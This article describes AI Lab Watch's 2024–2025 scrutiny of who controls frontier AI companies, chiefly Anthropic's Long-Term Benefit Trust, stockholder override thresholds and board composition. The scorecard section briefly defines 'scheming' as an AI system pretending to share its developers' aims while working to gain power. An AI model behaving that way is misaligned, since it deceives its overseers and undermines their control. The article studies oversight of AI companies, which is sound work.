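# AI Lab Watch on who controls the frontier AI companies, 2024 to 2025

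## What was AI Lab Watch, and why did it treat corporate control as a safety matter?

AI Lab Watch was a website and blog that assessed "frontier" AI companies, those building the most capable systems, on safety. These included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Zach Stein-Perlman, its only author, maintained it from April 2024 to September 2025. He worried that future AI systems might cause an existential catastrophe, and most of the site dealt with technical precautions such as testing models for dangerous abilities and guarding them against theft. A smaller part dealt with control of the companies, meaning who could order a halt to a dangerous system and who could overrule that order.

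### A one-person project

Stein-Perlman (2024) announced the site in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* on 30 April 2024, describing it as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people". Michael Keenan did most of the web development. Stein-Perlman collected actions that an AI company could take to reduce extreme risks, then used public information to mark each company on whether it was taking them.

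When a reader asked what the project was for, Stein-Perlman replied that his original goal had involved getting attention, but that he had realised weeks earlier that this would not happen and was launching largely to learn whether to continue. He thought a scorecard for the wider public would need a credible organisation behind it, recognisable experts to do the scoring, and criteria less focused on existential risk, and he expected someone else to produce one soon. In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published something close to this, the *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), in which expert reviewers graded six companies. AI Lab Watch remained a resource for insiders, and Stein-Perlman's own *Lab governance reading list* recommends it to "high-context AI safety people".

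AI Lab Watch added a blog and a set of reference pages to its scorecard. In May 2024 alone, Stein-Perlman published posts criticising Google DeepMind's new safety framework, the companies' limited use of outside evaluators, and Anthropic's unusual governance arrangement. The blog also went out as a free newsletter, and the *AI Lab Watch* entry in Reletter's newsletter directory lists 20 issues. One reference page listed the companies' safety commitments, and others tracked their lobbying and what AI Lab Watch's *New page* announcement called "integrity incidents". None of these affected the scores.

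In 2025 Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard from scratch and started a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, on the companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. That September he announced that he was no longer maintaining AI Lab Watch, though he might return to it or hand it to someone else.

### Who holds power in a company

In an ordinary American company, stockholders own the business and elect its directors. They also vote on a few large matters, such as a sale of the company or a change to its certificate of incorporation, the founding legal document that sets out share classes and board seats. The executives run the company from day to day and usually know far more about it than the directors do. The board approves major decisions and hires and fires the chief executive, so whoever can replace the directors can indirectly replace the chief executive.

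*The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, by the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), describes how this arrangement favours profit. Under the corporate law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, financial returns to stockholders should prevail when safety and profit conflict. In practice, a board has a good deal of room to be cautious, because judges seldom second-guess business decisions that directors made in good faith. But stockholders can still vote those directors out at the next board election.

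Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. This form changes what directors have to consider, but not who elects them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider the form weak on its own, because a company can use the public interest as a pretext, and neither a statement of purpose nor a duty to disclose will do much to stop it.

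They saw more promise in OpenAI's and Anthropic's attempts to change who chooses the directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's board chose its own successors. A profit cap limited investors' returns. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

Such structures exist elsewhere, chiefly in Denmark, where charitable foundations own many commercial firms. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these firms generally do about as well financially as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on their social effects. The known weakness is accountability, because when a board answers to nobody outside itself, no one has standing to object if it misunderstands its mission or drifts from it.

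### From corporate control to safety

The safety argument starts from a possibility that people in the field take seriously. A company may one day find that a system it sells, or is about to sell, is too dangerous, and that it ought to delay or withdraw the system at great cost.

Someone must then have the authority to decide this, and for now that person is inside the company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in current AI governance, reports that several AI companies have held back or restricted systems after their own tests, but no outside institution can force them to.

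Investors, business partners and employees who own shares stand to lose money if a company pauses because its tests turn up danger. If they elect the directors, or can change the rules under which others elect them, they can remove whoever decided to pause and have a successor reverse the decision. They may not even need to act, because a director who expects to lose the seat has a reason to keep quiet. A company's promise to pause therefore depends on how secure the people who would have to carry it out are in their positions.

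Others had raised this worry before Stein-Perlman. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a 2023 survey of experts by Schuett and colleagues, includes a suggestion from respondents that AI companies should have governance structures that let them trade profit for benefit to society. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were blunter in 2024, concluding that companies could not resist the incentive to cut corners without independent oversight. They singled out Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's original one as promising.

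OpenAI's original structure had already failed a test by then. In November 2023 the OpenAI nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the legal right to do. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, promptly hired Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman to rebuild the company's work there, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein have no doubt that many of OpenAI's best researchers would have followed. The board would then have controlled a company with little left in it. Within a week Altman was back as chief executive. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats, and one of them, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, later left the company. Microsoft gained a nonvoting seat on the new board but has since given it up.

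The episode shows the gap between formal power, which is what legal documents allow a body to do, and practical power, which is what it can do when investors, staff and executives resist. It is an imperfect test of the safety argument, because the board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with it and named no dangerous system that it wanted to stop. A board with a clear and frightening test result might have kept more of the staff on its side, but it might also have met fiercer resistance because a valuable product was at stake.

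Some critics doubt that a company's structure is the right place to look. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that caution at one company achieves little if its rivals rush ahead, and they fear that impressive-looking structures could lull regulators into doing less. Linch, a commenter on the launch post, raised a different problem with Stein-Perlman. OpenAI and Anthropic were the least bad companies on the scorecard, yet both depended on AI for their income. Google DeepMind was part of a large company with many other sources of revenue, and its staff held stock whose value, at least in the short term, depended mostly on other things. On this view, the pressure to release a product matters more than who has the right to resist it. But the two concerns are related, because people who resist a release need less protection when the pressure to release is weaker.

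### The questions of spring 2024

In late April 2024 Stein-Perlman sent lists of questions to several AI companies and about a week later, on 1 May, published most of them in *Questions for labs* (Stein-Perlman, 2024).

He asked Anthropic exactly when its safety policy required new tests of a model, and whether testing continued after release. He asked Meta, which let anyone download many of its models, whether any level of danger would make it stop releasing them. He asked several companies about independent testing before release, how many people had access to a model's weights (the files that make up the trained system), and how staff could raise safety concerns. He also asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft about the powers of investors, parent companies and internal review bodies.

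Some of the questions addressed weak points in the argument about control. He asked OpenAI what its staff would work on during a pause for safety, and whether the company was keeping itself financially able to pause. He asked Anthropic who sat on its board, and whether the Trust had elected a new director in the autumn of 2023, as the news site Vox had said it would. He also asked what formal powers Anthropic's investors had, whether they could replace directors, and how much of the company Google and Amazon owned. He marked these as the questions that interested him most.

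Stein-Perlman received only one reply, from a person writing in a personal capacity who answered none of the questions. He had failed to reach Microsoft at all. The lack of response is weak evidence of anything, because the companies had a week, he said he had not tried hard to get answers, and one reader observed that no sensible company would describe its duties to investors in writing without long talks with its lawyers. He conceded that the notice was short, but hoped that the answers to such basic questions were already written down somewhere.

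*Questions for labs* records in an update that Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic later sent corrections. He explained that Anthropic did mean its three-monthly tests to continue after a model's release, and that a drafting error had obscured this. He also said that a newly formalised policy let staff report breaches of the company's safety rules. Stein-Perlman welcomed both points, neither of which concerned who controlled the company, and noted that most of his questions for Anthropic remained open.

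Stein-Perlman asked the questions because he objected to companies "taking credit for stuff when it's very unclear that you should get credit", especially for internal governance and risk assessment. His chief example was the Trust. Anthropic presented it as a strength while withholding the terms on which stockholders could change or abolish it. He wrote that his friends gave the company far more credit for the Trust than the public facts supported. He put the burden of proof on the company making the claim, but he did not treat secrecy as proof of a sham. He allowed that Anthropic had tried to build great internal governance and might have succeeded.

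The AI Lab Watch post on commitments applied the same rule to good steps. It argued that a company that takes one should announce it and, where relevant, demonstrate it, partly because the company then earns fair credit and partly because others may copy it.

### What the scorecards measured

The 2024 scorecard had a category for internal governance. No complete list of its criteria, weights and company marks has been found, so the evidence for how it worked is partial. Dan H, a commenter whose organisation co-sponsored the California AI safety bill SB 1047, described the category soon after the launch. By his reading, 30% of its points were for policies protecting whistleblowers and 20% were for not using non-disparagement agreements, contracts that forbid people to criticise the company. Much of the rest seemed to him to depend on whether a company was a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation.

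Dan H thought this was backwards. He argued that old, large companies such as Microsoft and Google have procedures that restrain their leaders, and that their chief executives are easier to fire than OpenAI's proved to be. He also said that public benefit status mostly made a company harder to sue, and that the scorecard gave no points for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful but disputed some of the facts. If Dan H read the criteria correctly, his objection is a good one. Points for legal form reward formal power, and OpenAI's board had plenty of formal power in November 2023 but could not remove its chief executive for good. The questions Stein-Perlman was sending out in the same weeks were much more searching than this category of the scorecard.

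Anthropic's overall score in 2024 was 45%, which Stein-Perlman raised to 48% after the exchange with Hatfield-Dodds. In the rebuilt version of July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) gave it 27%. The rebuilt version used new criteria, so the drop is not evidence of a change in Anthropic's conduct. The seven categories now concerned safety practices, and none was devoted to internal governance or corporate control.

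| Category (weight) | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (27%) | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention (21%) | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research (14%) | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention (12%) | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security (12%) | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
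| Sharing information on risks (8%) | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning (6%) | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Weighted score | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

"Scheming" here means an AI system pretending to share its developers' aims while working to gain power. The overall score is the sum of each category's score multiplied by its weight. Anthropic's 44% in risk assessment contributes about 12 points and its 68% in safety research another 9.5, which together make up more than three quarters of its total.

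Stein-Perlman warned readers against relying on such arithmetic. He wrote on the site that the weights and many of the scores were "largely judgment calls", and added, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." When a reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked why the site displayed so many numbers, he answered that they conveyed real information and that he knew of no better design. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, or 37%, would even mean.

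He also cautioned that some important variables were hard to measure, and corporate control is probably one of them. An outsider can check whether a company has published a test report, but may need unreleased contracts to find out whether its investors could dismiss its directors. The Future of Life Institute still graded companies on governance and accountability. Its 2024 reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) kept the category. AI Lab Watch addressed control through blog posts and questions, and focused mostly on the Trust.

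## Could Anthropic's stockholders override the Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose most of its directors. It also gave stockholders a way to change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but did not announce how large a vote that would take. Stein-Perlman wrote about this override on 27 May 2024, and again on 12 June after obtaining Anthropic's certificate of incorporation.

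### The design of the Trust

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) described a body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

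The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The stock has almost no economic value, but it lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic must also notify them before it takes certain steps that could greatly change the company. The number of board seats they filled was to rise in stages, from one of five to two and then three. The third seat was due in May 2027 or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and in May 2024 TIME reported, citing the incorporation documents and Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, that the Trust would gain its second seat in July and its third in November.

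Anthropic's case for the Trust started from a limit of the public benefit corporation, whose directors still answer only to stockholders. Israel told TIME that the form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue over the mission. Anthropic argued that this matters more for AI than for most products, because much of the harm could fall on people who have no dealings with the company and can't opt out of the risk. The trustees would be "a different kind of stockholder" who considered those people's interests. Anthropic wanted them to give the company's leaders a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even when a rival might launch first. It did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business.

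Anthropic included the override because the Trust was an experiment. It wanted the arrangement to be hard to undo, but thought it rare to "get something like this right on the first try". It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but if they refused, "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could make the changes without them. The required majorities would grow as the Trust gained seats, since by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

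Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped to draft these arrangements, called the override "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They also listed some everyday checks. Trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before they appoint new trustees, and the company can refuse some of their requests for information, for instance to protect customers' secrets. The Trust Agreement, the contract that sets the trustees' powers, also allows both the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough to "enforce" the Trust.

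Some check of this kind is reasonable, given the risk of drift that McDonnell and Rozenshtein saw in foundation-owned companies, but it would defeat the purpose of the Trust if stockholders could use it too easily.

### The post of 27 May 2024

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) complained that outsiders could not tell which kind of check Anthropic had built, because the company had not said how large the supermajorities needed to override the Trust were. Even a high threshold might be easy to reach if a few investors held most of the votes, as he thought Amazon and Google might.

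He quoted the lawyers' sentence about enforcement and added, "I don't know what this means." The Trust Agreement might contain other weaknesses, but Anthropic had not published it. (Anthropic published it only in October 2026, among the exhibits to its stock-market filing; *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists them.) Anthropic had still not said whether the Trust had elected a director in the autumn of 2023, as Vox had reported it would.

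Stein-Perlman pointed out that the threat of an override alone could keep the trustees from acting against stockholders' interests. The Trust could provide real accountability only if the stockholders' powers were much weaker than the public facts allowed, or if the trustees were confident that stockholders would not use those powers.

He then concluded from the secrecy that the details were probably unflattering, because Anthropic knew what outsiders needed in order to judge the Trust and had chosen not to tell them. He could hardly imagine how publishing the details would otherwise hurt the company much, especially if it released only a few percentages. This went further than his questions of 1 May, when he had acknowledged that Anthropic might have built something excellent.

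He asked only that Anthropic publish the rules for changing the Trust, promise to announce any changes and say what the Trust was currently doing. He suggested that an auditor's opinion of the Trust Agreement might be enough. "I just object to the secrecy," he wrote, and he did not ask for the trustees to have as much power as possible. He accepted that some other group might need to step in if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate, or simply to satisfy investors.

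### Replies to the May post

Stein-Perlman cross-posted the piece to the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers agreed that Anthropic should say more but argued over the headline. One called "powerless" "a huge overstatement", because a power with legal and political limits is still a power. This reader would use the word only if investors could trivially stop the Trust from overriding their financial interests, for instance with a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. Another, who didn't define the term, put the chance that the Trust was powerless at "probably >10%" and offered to bet on it.

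The disagreement soon moved to OpenAI's board and its failed attempt to fire Altman. The first commenter thought the board had real power, since the firing might have succeeded in slightly different circumstances. Prediction markets had at times put the odds of Altman's quick return well below 50%. A critic replied that those odds only reflected traders' uncertainty, and that the board might have been bound to lose for reasons traders didn't know. The critic proposed a new title, "Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is as powerless as OpenAI's was".

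The critic's title is the fairer one. The Trust plainly had the right to elect directors, so "powerless" is the wrong word for it. But Anthropic built the Trust for extreme events, and its power would be of little use for safety if it failed in a crisis.

Another reader suggested that the terms might be strong, and that Anthropic kept them secret for fear of alarming investors, customers or staff who had just watched OpenAI's board throw its company into chaos. But major investors presumably knew the terms already, and Anthropic's leaders sometimes boasted that the Trust was independent and that some investors disliked it. These objections weaken the explanation but don't rule it out, because customers, staff and future investors had not seen the contract. Anthropic's silence was therefore poor evidence about the terms, though it left the company's claims unsupported.

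One commenter offered an innocent explanation for the enforcement clause. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who misbehave. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose and has no beneficiaries, so the law has to give someone else the right to sue. The commenter took the clause to mean that Anthropic could hold the trustees to the Trust's goals, but did not know whether Anthropic could also dissolve the Trust. In a later comment on his June 2024 post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman wrote that an independent person had told him the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its rules. He welcomed this but had not verified it, and remained "somewhat suspicious".

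Within days of the May post, Anthropic announced that the Trust had elected its first director, Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent. Anthropic did not explain why the election came months after the date Vox had given. Stein-Perlman also reported that Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic expected the company to publish more about its governance in future.

### Amazon and Google

The most useful reply came from Israel, who told TIME that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares in Anthropic, so they could not elect directors and their shares would not count towards a supermajority. The same was true of the stock sold in Anthropic's Series B, its second large fundraising round. The failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought much of that stock. A person familiar with the matter added that Amazon and Google each owned less than 15% of the company.

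If Israel was right, neither of the two companies could vote to abolish the Trust, so Stein-Perlman's worry about them was mistaken. His more general worry remained, because Israel did not say who held the votes. A few other investors might still have held a large block, and excluding the non-voting shares makes every remaining holder's portion of the vote larger.

Voting power could also shift when stock is sold. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the non-voting stock, which mainly belongs to Anthropic's business partners, generally becomes voting stock when its holders sell it to an unaffiliated buyer. The terms in 2024 may have differed.

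Investors can also have influence without votes. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit research group, asked in TIME what would happen if Anthropic ran short of money and had to accept a large technology company's terms to keep up with its rivals. The board might then give way even though the Trust still had all its formal powers.

Israel also told TIME that investors asked him in November 2023 whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, partly because even directors elected by the Trust owe legal duties to stockholders. His answer was meant to reassure investors, but it should make anyone who relies on the Trust in a crisis less confident. TIME concluded that the Trust's directors would in practice face much the same incentives as the other directors.

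### What the certificate revealed

Anthropic had filed the missing percentages with the State of Delaware, and Stein-Perlman obtained them on 11 June 2024. He reported the next day in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that stockholders could change the Trust's terms in the certificate in either of two ways. In the first, the founders, the Series A investors (from the company's first large fundraising round) and the later investors with voting stock each had to approve the change separately. In the second, all voting stock except the Trust's own Class T shares was counted together. The requirements for both became stricter in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained its third seat.

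| Approval needed | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Or a single vote of all voting stock | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| And, with either route, the board | At least 75% | At least 75% |

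Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently large supermajorities" was "odd and misleading" if it referred to these rules. He did not explain why, but one likely reason is that the separate votes required only simple majorities until November 2025. He acknowledged that the company might have been describing the Trust Agreement instead.

He could not work out how the votes would fall, because he did not know who owned which shares. An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that each voting share carries one vote and that ownership looks like this:

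| Holder (invented figures) | Shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 40 | 40 |
| Employees with voting common stock | 10 | 10 |
| Series A investors | 15 | 15 |
| Later investors with voting preferred stock | 35 | 35 |
| Amazon and Google | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 130 | 100 |

First, suppose the investors want to take away the Trust's seats and the founders refuse. The separate votes fail because the founders have to approve the change in their own vote. The single vote also fails because, even with the employees on their side, the investors have only 60 votes and need 75, or 85 from November 2025. The founders can block a single vote if they hold more than 25% of all votes under the earlier rule, or more than 15% under the later one.

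New investment could weaken this veto. If Anthropic issued another 200 voting shares to investors, the founders' 40 votes would be about 13% of the 300 total. The other holders could then reach 85% without the founders, but would need 255 of their own 260 votes.

Before November 2025, founders and investors acting together would have needed a little more than 45 of the 100 votes: just over 20 from the founders, 7.5 from the Series A investors and 17.5 from the later investors. The employees' votes would not have mattered. From November 2025 the same route takes about 64 votes. It also becomes harder to outvote a minority of founders. If Anthropic's seven co-founders held equal stakes, four could carry the founders' vote under the earlier rule, but six would have to agree under the later one.

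On figures like these, the founders protect the Trust from outside investors, and the stockholder vote gives it little protection if the founders themselves turn against it. They could not remove it with the employees' help alone, because both routes would still require investors' votes. (The structure in Anthropic's 2026 filing is different. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust.)

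The board requirement covers much of this gap. A change needs the support of three quarters of the five directors, which means four. Once the Trust has elected three directors, at least two of those four must be people whom the trustees chose and can remove. Two Trust-elected directors are enough to block a change, and the schedule allowed the Trust to have two from July 2024. Stein-Perlman thought the board requirement would give the Trust "tons of protection" against changes to the certificate. That protection still depends on the trustees filling their board seats, and on directors resisting stockholders to whom they owe legal duties.

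In a later comment, after trying to work out who owned what, Stein-Perlman tentatively called the stockholder thresholds "super reasonable". So at least one detail Anthropic had kept vague did not look bad to him once he saw it, which counts against the inference he had drawn in May.

### The missing Trust Agreement

Stein-Perlman found no serious problem in the rest of the certificate. It contained several further protections for the Trust, which seemed to him "consistent with Anthropic actually trying to give the Trust some effective independence". One required that the trustees receive five days' notice before a transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes. He would have preferred a 2% threshold, but did not know what drawbacks that would have for the company. He warned that he had no background in corporate law and would probably miss a well-hidden loophole.

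The certificate could not settle whether stockholders could override the Trust by another route. Morley and colleagues had written that the certificate, the Trust Agreement and the related contracts all used "a single, harmonized set of processes" for important amendments. They had also written that a supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent, but had not mentioned a board vote. If the Trust Agreement allowed amendment by the stockholder vote without the board vote, the Trust's best protection would apply to only one of the documents that gave it power. More than two years later, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no stockholder override in a newer version of the certificate and concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the Trust Agreement.

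Stein-Perlman had reached a similar view by June 2024. He called finding nothing bad in the certificate "a small positive update" and considered the voting thresholds the only new information of even moderate importance. He still did not know who held the votes, why the Trust's first appointment had come late or what the enforcement clause allowed. He expected most of the stockholders' power over the Trust to come from the Trust Agreement, which he could not see, and wrote that his original concerns "all still stand in some form".

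## What happened to the Trust after the criticism?

Stein-Perlman could not read the Trust Agreement in 2024, but the Trust's actions were public. Two of its five trustee seats were vacant. The number of Anthropic directors it could elect grew, reaching three of five in November 2024.

### The first director

In May 2024, days after *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* appeared, Anthropic announced Jay Kreps's election to its board. Anthropic also said that another director, Luke Muehlhauser, was leaving to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker.

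Readers of the post argued about the timing of the appointment, but nobody produced evidence either way. One was about 75% confident that Anthropic had chosen that moment to head off bad publicity, though this reader assumed the appointment had been under way for a while. Stein-Perlman guessed that the timing was a coincidence or a response to questions from inside the company.

The same reader noticed that the board still had four directors. Anthropic had said the Trust would add a fifth, but Muehlhauser left as Kreps arrived. Stein-Perlman saw nothing suspicious in the departure, but he wished someone focused on safety had taken the seat.

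He stopped worrying about the schedule once TIME had reported the dates of the Trust's next seats.

The Trust used its new rights slowly. It elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025, six months after it gained the right to elect a majority of the board. After that, two of the five directors were the trustees' picks. The schedule set no deadline for using each right, so the delay broke no known rule, and it is not evidence that stockholders were obstructing the Trust. The simpler explanation is that a small group of trustees was slow to fill its board seats, and changing the voting threshold would not fix that.

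### The 61% clause

In late 2025 Drake Thomas posted online a scan of the March 2025 version of Anthropic's certificate, which he had bought from the state of Delaware for $60. He had no problem with most of it, but he was troubled by a clause that Anthropic had added sometime after the 2023 version.

The clause covered matters listed in a separate contract, the Investors' Rights Agreement. Board approval of anything on that list might require either the vote of the director whom the preferred stockholders elected or the votes of at least 61% of the directors then serving. Three directors out of five is 60%, so it is hard to see a reason for choosing 61% other than to stop three votes from being enough, although the drafters may have had some other group of three in mind.

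Suppose the Trust has filled its three board seats, the chief executive and the investors' director hold the other two, and the Trust's directors want to do something on the list.

| Who votes in favour | Share of directors | Result on a listed matter |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust's three | 60% | Fails |
| The Trust's three and the chief executive | 80% | Passes |
| The Trust's three and the investors' director | 80% | Passes |
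| The chief executive and the investors' director | 40% | Fails |

So under the clause, the investors' director needed one ally to block the Trust's three directors. Those three could still block anything the other two wanted.

That distinction matters in a crisis, because the board has to actively decide to replace a chief executive who refuses to halt a dangerous project. Thomas thought it plausible that the clause covered dismissing the chief executive, but he could not tell without the Investors' Rights Agreement. If the list covered only matters such as new share issues, the clause would have had little to do with safety. He called it "somewhat concerning" and moderately lowered his estimate of the Trust's power.

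The same paragraph of the certificate gave the chief executive, if he was a director, a second vote to break ties. He could not use it when he had a conflict of interest, so presumably he could not use it to save his own job.

Stein-Perlman had put nearly every past version of the certificate online, but replied that he had not compared them carefully and had not noticed the clause. The clause may not have been in the version he analysed in June 2024. As far as he knew, only lawyers who worked for or advised Anthropic had read the certificate, and he suggested that an independent lawyer should read it sceptically.

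Anthropic dropped the clause from the certificate it adopted in September 2026 but kept the chief executive's tie-breaking vote, according to loops.

### Who made up the majority?

Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board in February 2026. On 14 April, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, also joined, and Anthropic announced that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board". The Trust had gained the right to appoint a majority seventeen months earlier.

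The board now had seven members, so a majority was four. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan were three of the four. Because Anthropic had not mentioned the Trust when it announced Liddell's appointment, Stein-Perlman guessed that the fourth was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. The explanation offered in that discussion was that common stockholders had originally elected her, that control of her seat passed to the Trust in November 2024, and that the Trust never replaced her.

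The makeup of the old board supports this. If the Trust controlled three of the five seats, and Dario Amodei and the investors' director, Yasmin Razavi, held the other two, then Daniela Amodei must have held one of the Trust's seats.

loops came to a different answer from the September 2026 certificate, under which the Trust elects four directors, common stockholders two and preferred stockholders one. On this account the Amodeis hold the two common seats, which makes Liddell the Trust's fourth director by elimination. The two readings give different histories:

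| Date | Directors | Trust's, counting Liddell | Trust's, counting Daniela Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Hastings joined, May 2025 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| After Liddell joined, February 2026 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| After Narasimhan joined, April 2026 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| After Kreps left, May 2026 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

If Anthropic was counting Amodei toward the Trust's majority, the Trust already had that majority in 2025, and the word "now" in the April announcement is odd. The word fits better if Anthropic was counting Liddell. Both accounts could still be right about different periods, if Amodei held a Trust seat on the old board and moved to a common stockholders' seat when the board grew. Whether she counts matters because a president whom the trustees merely left in place is not much of an independent check on the company she helps run.

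On either reading, the majority lasted just over five weeks. Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026, which loops thought was presumably because of a conflict of interest. His departure left the board split three to three, with Dario Amodei holding the tie-breaking vote. The Trust's directors could then not outvote the other three or, in most cases, block their decisions. The trustees could have ended the split at any time by electing someone, but the seat was still empty on 7 October.

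### Trustees without AI safety specialists

The Trust's membership changed even more than the board's. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to head AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. They were the two trustees Stein-Perlman regarded as AI safety experts. He was annoyed to learn of Matheny's exit only months later, and pleased when Anthropic began listing its directors and trustees on a permanent page.

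| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | Bahl, Christiano, Robinson, Shah |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | Bahl, Robinson, Shah |
| By October 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | Bahl, Fontaine, Robinson, Shah |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson leave | Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | Bernanke, Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah |
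| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | Bernanke, Fontaine, Shah |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | Bernanke, Fontaine, Shah, Stubbs |

None of the newcomers is a specialist in AI safety. Cuéllar, a former judge, came closest, having helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models. Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve. Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist. He had advised a Harvard faculty on generative AI and helped it get access to Anthropic's model, Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who has chaired the Trust since the start, works in global health.

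Anthropic gave reasons for each appointment. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic (2026) said the Trust's membership reflected AI's effects on health, international security and society as a whole, and Shah added that the Trust needed people who understood competition between states. Anthropic (2026) said Bernanke could help it foresee AI's effects on jobs and economies. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following evidence even against the prevailing view in his field.

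These are sensible reasons for wanting such people on the Trust, but they don't explain why no seat went to a successor to Christiano, particularly as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* had listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields. Anthropic repeated the list in its October 2026 filing to go public and wrote that it intended the Trust to have that expertise.

Thomas worried more about the trustees' knowledge of AI safety and how engaged they were than about their legal powers. In its safety policy, Anthropic had promised to give the Trust the results of its tests for dangerous abilities and quarterly reports on whether the company was following its own rules. A trustee who cannot judge those results has to rely on the account of the executives the Trust is meant to check, and may not realise when the Trust should use its right to replace directors.

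Trustees may not need technical training, because they choose directors and give advice rather than evaluate models, and they can consult people who do. Former officials with established reputations may also be harder to pressure than researchers who hope to keep working in the industry. A lack of technical training doesn't imply indifference to AI's risks, either. One commenter pointed out that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

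But that reply leaves AI safety expertise to the directors, and they have no more of it than the trustees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, lists Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan at least comes from an industry that has to test dangerous products before it sells them. Mowshowitz thought the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems a fair description of its members.

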